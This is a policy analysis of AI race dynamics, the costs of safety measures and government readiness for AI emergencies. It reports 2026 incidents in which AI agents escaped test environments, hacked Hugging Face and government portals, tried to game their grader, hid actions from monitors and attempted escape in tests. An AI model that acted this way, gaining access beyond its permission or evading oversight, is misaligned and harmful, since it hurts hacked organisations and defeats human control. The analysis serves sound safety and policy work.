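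The fear is much stronger if AI soon begins to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. But the builders are also least likely to stay in control in that situation. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attacked other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei writes that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

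OpenAI is one of the leading companies in the leading country, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Being ahead of China did not prevent these incidents, and a leader will usually encounter each new danger first. The leader can study the danger before others face it and hold back a model that a careless follower would have released, but a lead protects against loss of control only to the extent that the leader is willing to take the time to do so.

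### How a race wears away safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out mathematically how sensible competitors can end up taking enormous risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow it down:

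score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the risk of disaster then depends only on that team's safety level. If the level is 0.7, the team's AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from the largest possible lead in capability. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

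Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose the same safety level, each has an even chance of winning. A team that then lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes one point more likely to win. At a safety level of 0.8, this raises its expected payoff by 0.8 of a point, because the winner's AI works only 80% of the time. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team until the level falls to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

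Both teams end up there, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each team succeeds a quarter of the time, half as often as if both had taken every precaution, but neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. With n teams, the general result is

safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster in several races, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

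| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams and a greater reward for skill always lower the danger. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

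The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level follows a simple rule, again up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ e

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 1, meaning that its rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, and would take that risk. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by dropping every precaution. If e were 0.5, the rival would mind losing less, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6.

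This supports the case for leadership, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. It also shows how a country could lengthen its lead but become less safe by increasing hostility. If export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and hostility from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

The model is simplified, and its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes that cutting corners always saves time, but Parrack points out that failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might be no slower. It treats the teams' capabilities as separate, although real followers copy the leader. It also assumes that the race has one finish and one winner, that no government inspects developers or enforces a deal, and that a disaster does the same harm however well a country has prepared.

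Secrecy makes the race safer in the model, but it would also make it impossible for governments to check what the other side is doing, which they have to do if they want to agree on a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. A government would start such a race only if it believed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed the same would have good reason to attack before it lost. Such powerful AI would also be very hard to control, and a government that did control it might no longer need its citizens' consent. If superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, then the race could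 bring war, loss of control and the end of the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. An example with invented scores shows when this is true. If both countries hold back, each gets 100. If only one races and there is no disaster, it gets 120 and the other gets 20. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 60. A disaster can happen only if at least one country races, and it leaves both with 0.

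| Chance that a race ends in disaster | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too |
|---|---|
| 10% | Racing is better even if it is certain |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 33% |

At a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 108, so a rival's promise to stop is no reason for a government to stop. At 50%, racing alone is worth only 60, and even modest confidence that the rival will keep its promise is reason enough to stop. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a race is about how likely disaster is. But both governments have to reach the same view, because if only one of them thinks the chance is 50%, the other will keep racing.

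The argument is much stronger against an all-out race to superintelligence than against ordinary efforts to stay ahead in chips, cyber defence or the use of AI in hospitals. Those efforts don't threaten a rival with permanent defeat.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a dangerous race, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. Each state expects this, so none tries. The three argue that countries are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the situation more stable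 by being clear about how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. Their plan also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing hard in chips and in the everyday use of AI.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage is attractive because rivals who distrust each other could slow the race without signing an agreement. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree that it needs little cooperation, but they rate the risk of war as high. They also think lab security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign states to monitor and sabotage the labs' work. Parrack wants American labs to become secure against states as well, which would protect the American lead but weaken this kind of deterrence.

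The threat also needs a clear trigger. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but from outside, a training run meant to secure world domination looks much like one meant to produce a commercial product. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion.

### An internationally agreed halt

Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers can show that continuing is safe, which they say could take decades. Countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and decide later whether to use it. Barnett and Scher consider this the only path with a low risk of losing control of AI, though they concede that it would be difficult to set up and would delay AI's benefits.

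Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits of the technology are great, and that careful companies can build it safely.

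Whether a halt is feasible depends largely on whether countries could check that others were complying. Encouragingly, in the study of Huawei's data centre, researchers found the site and estimated its size from photographs. But their 90% range was 36,000 to 141,000 H100 chips, and they could not see what the chips were doing, so a treaty would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the buildings. A treaty would also become harder to enforce if better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

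Governments could start with steps that don't commit them to halting AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the United States and China to use talks in September 2026 to share their fears about losing control of AI and start discussing the speed of development. Governments could also build an off switch. Even a country that expects to keep its lead has reason to want one, since it might need to stop its own companies.

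### Countries that cannot lead

Most governments have no lead in AI that they could give up. Britain, Australia or Kenya could spend its whole science budget on frontier models and still be far behind the United States and China in chips. In the race model, adding another serious competitor usually raises the chance of disaster. When µ and e are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, going from two teams to three raises that chance from 50% to 67%.

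Countries outside the AI race are still exposed to its risks. Parrack lists places that OpenAI's agents reached during the summer of 2026, including a private portal for Australian Medicare statistics, an app for parks in New South Wales and a German software wiki. Neither country had built the agents or could have ordered OpenAI to test them longer. Such a government can protect its own hospitals and power companies, rehearse for an attack, and decide in advance whom it would call at a company like OpenAI at any hour. None of this requires a frontier model or puts a country outside the race further behind.

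Some smaller states also have more influence over AI than you would expect from the models they build. Making the most advanced chips depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so export controls work only with those countries' help. Their governments could ask for something in return, such as early warning of incidents or access to new models for testing. Britain already has a say in how companies test their models through its AI Security Institute, although the institute depends on the companies' goodwill.

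A country without its own models relies on foreign companies and governments for its defences. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and an American government could one day make that choice for political reasons. A smaller state can reduce this danger by keeping enough experts and computing power to run and examine open-weight models itself. Given the present gap between those models and the leading ones, its defenders would be about half a year behind the best attackers. That delay is worrying, but this approach costs far less than trying to lead in AI.

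## Does preparing for disaster slow a country down?

A country with no frontier AI developers can rehearse for an AI disaster without slowing AI development. For the United States and China, the effect depends on which preparations they make. Installing a backup generator in a hospital doesn't delay any AI model, but the purpose of a legal limit on how fast AI improves would be to slow development.

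### Five kinds of measure

The table ranks the main kinds of measure by how much they slow development, from least to most. The ranking is partly a judgement, because some of the effects are hard to quantify.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Cost in speed | Safety it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, exercises, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure | Taxpayers, hospitals and utilities | Almost none | Less damage when something goes wrong |
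| Duties to share information | Developers | Very little | Earlier warning |
| Testing before release | Developers and waiting customers | Days or weeks per model | Fewer dangerous models in public hands |
| Approval before release | Developers, especially small ones, and customers | Weeks or months, with no fixed end | Protection against careless developers |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Everyone who would gain from better AI | As much as the limit requires | Time for the other measures to work |

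Money is rarely the main obstacle to the cheapest kind of preparation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. The Center for a New American Security estimated that just four American companies would invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, nearly 4,000 times as much.

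Experts are harder to find. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, roughly as many people as the whole technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people in the world work on technology for checking whether countries are keeping an AI agreement. A government that hires 30 engineers from AI companies will hardly slow the companies down, but it may weaken their safety teams, whose members are probably the most likely to want government work.

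Rules that require AI firms to disclose information take up the time of staff and lawyers and may expose trade secrets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave, which suggests that firms can manage this kind of disclosure. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 and checks would cost another €3,000–7,500, together about 5–9% of the system's price. But that estimate covered products such as software for screening job applicants, so it is little use for judging the cost for frontier models.

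Testing models before release slows a country down more, because customers have to wait for them. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, customers who wait 30 days, the length of the voluntary American access window, have models that can complete tasks about 9% shorter than they would have had without the wait. Development of the most advanced models may slow less, since developers can work on the next model during the tests.

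Testing a model just before release can be too late, as it would have been for the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Tests can also cause accidents. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

Some bills in Congress would require approval before release. This lets a regulator stop a careless company, but the company can't know how long it will wait. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, which is longer than the highest estimate of the American lead in AI models. Much of the delay depends on staffing. After drug companies began paying fees for more reviewers in 1992, typical approval times roughly halved within a decade. A government that trains AI testers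 now could therefore make any later approval system much faster.

Limits on capability growth slow a country down the most, and they protect people only if someone uses the extra time well. "Pacing buys time, not safety," said Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. A year's delay would help a country much more if it had already started training inspectors and repairing hospital networks.

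### Whether a disaster would stop progress anyway

CNAS argues that good risk management helps a country to lead in AI. It keeps the public's trust, gives the country more influence over global standards, and makes a catastrophe less likely. A practised response also makes a smaller accident less likely to cause a panic that sets American AI back by years. The main historical evidence CNAS offers is nuclear power. It says the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 derailed nuclear power's development for decades.

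The dates do not fit that account well. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, before either accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to less than half that rate after the 1973 oil crisis. Construction costs ran far over budget, and high interest rates made the long delays more expensive. After Three Mile Island, regulators tightened the rules, and plants already under construction took longer to finish. But stricter safety rules had also caused some of the earlier rise in costs, so opponents of regulation can cite the same history.

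Chernobyl supports CNAS's argument better in some countries than in others. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and Italy closed its reactors, while France kept building them.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 supports the argument more strongly. Germany shut eight reactors within months, and by late 2013 Japan had none running. These reactors were already built, so neither construction costs nor weak demand can easily explain the sudden closures. Before the accident, Germany was planning to give up nuclear power, but had recently decided to phase it out more slowly.

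Even if accidents cause a backlash, preparation may not prevent one. At Three Mile Island the containment building held and the accident caused little or no detectable harm to health, yet about 140,000 people fled after confused official advice. A better-rehearsed response might have calmed them. Afterwards the industry created its own inspection body, and the output of American reactors rose from under 60% of their maximum in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. Mergers and better management also contributed, but the extra attention to safety did not stop the plants from producing more.

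The longer a disaster would halt AI progress, the more delay the backlash argument can justify. Suppose preparation lowers the chance of a disaster by five percentage points. If a disaster would halt progress for two years, preparation saves 5% of two years on average, or about five weeks. Preparation that delays AI by more than that slows progress overall. If the halt would last 20 years, preparation saves an average of one year.

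A two-year halt to the riskiest work is easier to imagine than a 20-year halt to all of AI. Hospitals, armies and millions of office workers already use the technology, and governments would worry about rivals that carried on. But even a partial backlash could do damage. IFP fears broad bans on new data centres, which would slow useful AI as well as dangerous AI. The CNAS argument is therefore a good reason to take the cheap measures, but it cannot by itself justify a long delay, which would have to be justified by the lives it might save.

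### Capture, leftover rules and false confidence

Rules can slow a country while doing little for safety. One danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Large firms can gain even from costly rules. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown could strengthen the leading labs just as others try to catch up.

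AI companies' own proposals raise the suspicion that safety rules would favor the companies proposing them. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier models go through testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and that there be a power to block or reverse their release. His company, Anthropic, could afford this more easily than most of its competitors.

The history of American aviation suggests how to limit the danger. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly where, and it admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. Congress then ended that control but kept safety inspections, and flying continued to become cheaper and safer. The board's power to decide who could compete had protected large airlines. An AI regulator would probably be safer from capture if it judged models against published standards and had no say over how many companies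 the market needed. Exempting firms too small to build frontier models would also help.

Rules can also outlast the fear that produced them. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave American investigators 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Preparedness budgets tend to shrink once the fear fades, because a legislature has to renew them, while most rules stay in force until it repeals them. An expiry date makes politicians reconsider a rule, though they may still keep it.

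Preparation may also encourage people to take more risks. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and a test cuts that to 0.4%. If the company feels safer and releases two and a half times as many models, the yearly risk returns to its original level. When public money pays for the defences, developers also bear less of the cost of their mistakes, much as banks do if they expect a government rescue.

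People rarely cancel out the whole benefit of a precaution by taking more risks. Some economists argued in the 1970s that safer cars would lead people to drive more recklessly, but later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found that any such effect was small. AI companies may be different, because they compete on speed and a convincing safety test gives them a reason to go faster.

### The slowdown of 2026

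AI companies tested some of these ideas in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

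Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks. In the spring, its product teams had already stopped work on most new features, and the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff found problems in over 10% of those tasks, such as ways for a model to cheat.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

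These pauses covered only part of the companies' work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping. By December the closest open-weight model was still about three months behind the best closed ones, so rivals had not used the pauses to catch up. Nobody can tell how large the gap would have been without the pauses.

OpenAI also said its new monitoring will keep using computing power, roughly 20% as much as the model activity it checks. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a 20% overhead on all of a lab's computing would slow its research by about 9%, or a month a year. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because much of the computing needs no monitoring. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which its models used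 tools, so extending it sooner might have prevented some of the later delay.

The extra work did make people safer. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the internet uses, so the repair helped many others besides OpenAI.

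To test whether its spring clean-up was worthwhile, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of the flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Models without this training misbehaved less. Concentrating so many flawed tasks in one model exaggerates the effect, but the experiment is some evidence that a month spent on repairs can prevent serious trouble.

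AI companies showed false confidence several times in the same months. On 19 August Axios reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed its own pause and admitted that its test environments had largely relied on a single layer of defence. OpenAI described its new barriers to the internet in August, a few weeks before the September breach. Reuters reports that outside evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

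The pauses did not end the misbehaviour either. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test where it could not finish its task any other way. Some of the incidents under investigation came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

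OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that companies can voluntarily pause some AI training, but their pauses are a poor guide to what a government could expect in a harder case. Both companies acted after embarrassing failures and within weeks of each other, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

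### Whether low-regret measures are enough

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. IFP responded with 23 measures that it thinks the government should take whether or not it ever needs to slow that research. It looked for measures that focus on serious and irreversible harms, do not hold back the use of existing AI, and cost little or bring other benefits if the danger proves small. It also looked for measures that would not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could misuse.

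The package includes a larger CAISI, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and better cyber and biological defences. It also includes tighter export controls and faster construction of data centres and power supplies, which not everyone would call low-regret. Someone who thinks frontier AI is already moving too fast may regret new data centres, and export controls could make China more hostile.

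Under IFP's plan, if automated research crossed an agreed risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. But CAISI has yet to write the guidelines that would set the thresholds, and the technology for checking compliance abroad is immature. Fist and colleagues warn that without that technology, pacing could in practice mean a full pause. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, so there may be little time to prepare.

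Low-regret measures may still do too little if the danger is great. Suppose a disaster would cost 200. A low-regret package costs 1 and removes 30% of the danger, while compulsory approval costs 10 and removes another 40% of the original danger. The package is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above about 1.7%, and approval is worth adding if the chance is above 12.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% can agree on the package, but the package alone leaves 70% of the danger, and the second person would be right to want approval too.

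The most useful low-regret measures may therefore be those that make stronger measures possible later. Trained testers would shorten the delays an approval system would cause, and better ways of checking compliance would make a joint slowdown with China more credible. Some of this work has to start early, since even developing the option to protect some model weights from a hostile state could take years, according to CSET.

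None of IFP's 23 measures would let the government order a company to stop a dangerous model. Such a power would barely slow development until someone used it. But a president could also use it to punish a disfavoured company, so it might fail IFP's test against powers that others could misuse. A government that expects severe danger would have to accept some of that risk, and could reduce it by requiring a court to review each order within days.

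## What a government must be able to do in an AI emergency

An order to stop a dangerous AI model is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time and know whom to send the order to. Suppose that on a Friday evening an engineer at a Californian AI company discovers that agents running on an unreleased model have left their test environment. They have logged in to systems at a cloud company in Texas and a German firm that supplies hospital software. The hospitals are still working normally, and the engineer doesn't know where else the agents have been.

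The main studies of AI emergencies agree on much of what a government would need to do next, but they expect it to fail at different points, and any one of these failures could be enough to defeat the response. Wasil and colleagues worry that the warning would never reach anyone senior enough to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, concluded in September 2025 that British ministers lack the legal powers to intervene. Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what happens after the alarm in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, and worries that leaders would not dare to shut down anything important because the shutdown itself would do so much harm.

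### The first sign

The company's staff will usually have the first chance to notice an escape, but they may not recognise it. OpenAI had several warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes in Artifactory, a service that supplies them with approved software |
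| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
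| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |

Each time, somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem. In June, the staff on call traced the alarm to a hacking test, where hacking was expected. In July, engineers repaired a serious break-in and restarted the tests within two days, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' message board mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

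A government inspector on site at OpenAI who had heard about both the May observations and the June alarm could have asked why the tests were still running. The inspector would probably not have known more about hacking than OpenAI's engineers, but the question didn't require that expertise or a theory of the model's goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators for governments and companies to watch, including scheming and deception, which are hard to detect. The June alarm came from something much easier to detect, a scan of OpenAI's internal network.

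The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After a breach like that, a company can't be sure that its records are complete or its messages private. The engineer in the Friday scenario should therefore call the government on a line that doesn't run through the company's network, which someone must set up beforehand.

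### Who must hear about it

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to report serious AI incidents.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
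| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code interprets as 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually 15 days | National authorities |

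The EU's duties for high-risk systems were mostly due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. The amendment kept the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026.

None of these laws clearly covers the Friday escape. California's law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, so the company's lawyers could spend the weekend disputing whether that exception applies. The EU's duties apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and this one is unreleased.

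Even with a clear duty to report, a warning could come too late, because the deadline usually runs from when the company notices the incident. A 15-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have fallen on 3 August, three weeks after the agents finished breaking into Hugging Face. Under a 24-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, still a week too late to prevent the break-in.

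*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require earlier reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would give its reasons for believing that the model does not threaten national security. It would then have 24 hours to report anything that weakened one of those reasons. If the same rule covered models in testing, and OpenAI had claimed that its test environment kept agents off the internet, it might have had to report the alarm of 27 June almost two weeks before the break-in.

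The drawback of requiring companies to report every security incident within a day is that a small office would probably miss the few that mattered. AI companies were examining tens of thousands of incidents in 2026. A narrower rule might work better. For example, companies could report immediately whenever a model reaches a computer outside the company, and summarize everything else monthly.

The owners of hacked computers need to know first, because they can change their passwords and look for damage. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of noticing the intrusion. Other victims waited much longer. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. On 24 July the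 Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a statement about the attack on Hugging Face, apparently unaware that an agent from the same company had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

Australia already knew of a similar gap. In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, had no legal authority to make outside organisations tell it about breaches that affected its credentials. Governments can't rely on publicity to fill gaps like this. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, although some employees said they had known for weeks.

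In the Friday scenario, a report to Sacramento would do little to help the German hospital supplier. The company should have to warn both victims directly, and the American government should call the German government.

### Who decides that it is an emergency

A company can meet every reporting deadline without anyone in government acting. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says that "reporting is not response" and points out that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California's Office of Emergency Services can read the company's report, but SB 53 does not let it stop a model.

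Suppose the company calls Washington on Friday night. Wasil and colleagues fear the official who answers won't know whom to tell, or will tell someone senior who doesn't see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security matter. They suggest a guidebook with flowcharts and the phone numbers of AI companies and cloud providers, like the one the US Department of Transportation publishes for emergency crews. If an AI system is improving itself dangerously fast, they want the government to halt its development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts, all within 48 hours.

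That requires agreement on what counts as a loss of control, and definitions differ. Gruetzemacher uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July escape would not qualify, because OpenAI began containing its agents the day after it noticed them. It might qualify under the broader definition used by Somani and colleagues, in which human oversight fails to constrain the AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. The term also appears in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes, so the definition can have legal consequences.

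A severity scale would avoid much of this argument. Britain has one for cyberattacks. Its cyber security centre placed 204 of the 429 incidents in its latest annual review in the top three categories, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. An AI scale could also settle who takes charge. A specialist agency could handle an escape that the company had already stopped, and a minister could take over if the agents were still spreading. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

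### What exercises revealed

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran that year. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Halfway through, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

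The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks immediately. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

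This is a strong argument for requiring companies to admit quickly what their AI systems have done. In the Friday scenario, the Texan and German firms know that someone has broken in, but they can't tell that it was an AI system. If the company says nothing until Monday, officials in Berlin may spend the weekend suspecting Russia. The company could tell them in a phone call of a few minutes what investigators might need weeks to prove.

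The players also doubted that the United States could shut down selected systems or that anyone knew which ones to choose, and they said the country had no plan for doing so. Some thought the public might have to help by destroying infected machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. Players in all four exercises wanted a private channel to Beijing, which the two governments would have to open before a crisis. Chatham House suggests adapting existing arrangements. For example, the Financial Stability Board's procedures for coordinating in a crisis could be extended to financial shocks caused by AI.

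The exercises can't show how likely any of this is. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but the scenario's writers had already spread the agents through the world's computers. One of the four groups consisted mostly of junior analysts and included no current or former senior officials. The more reliable finding is that people with government experience kept asking for information and powers they didn't think the government had.

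### Emergency powers and their abuse

By Saturday morning the company has stopped the test, but it wants to keep other copies of the model working on its research. Officials want every copy off until they know how the agents got out. If the company refuses, officials need the legal power to order the shutdown.

CLTR wants British ministers to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote CLTR's report, told TIME that ministers might pull the existing levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". The Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 does let ministers make sweeping temporary regulations in an emergency, but officials would have to draft them over the weekend, and a company in California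 might ignore them. The government could more easily cut off access to the model within Britain or give orders to data centres there.

The European Commission can now require a company to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, but only if the model is on the European market. The United States has only piecemeal powers. A court can authorise the FBI to clean up hacked computers, as one in Texas did in 2021, when agents removed hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers without asking the owners first. That power might help the two victims. No American law was written to make a company switch off its own model, so a president would have to interpret an older law broadly to do so.

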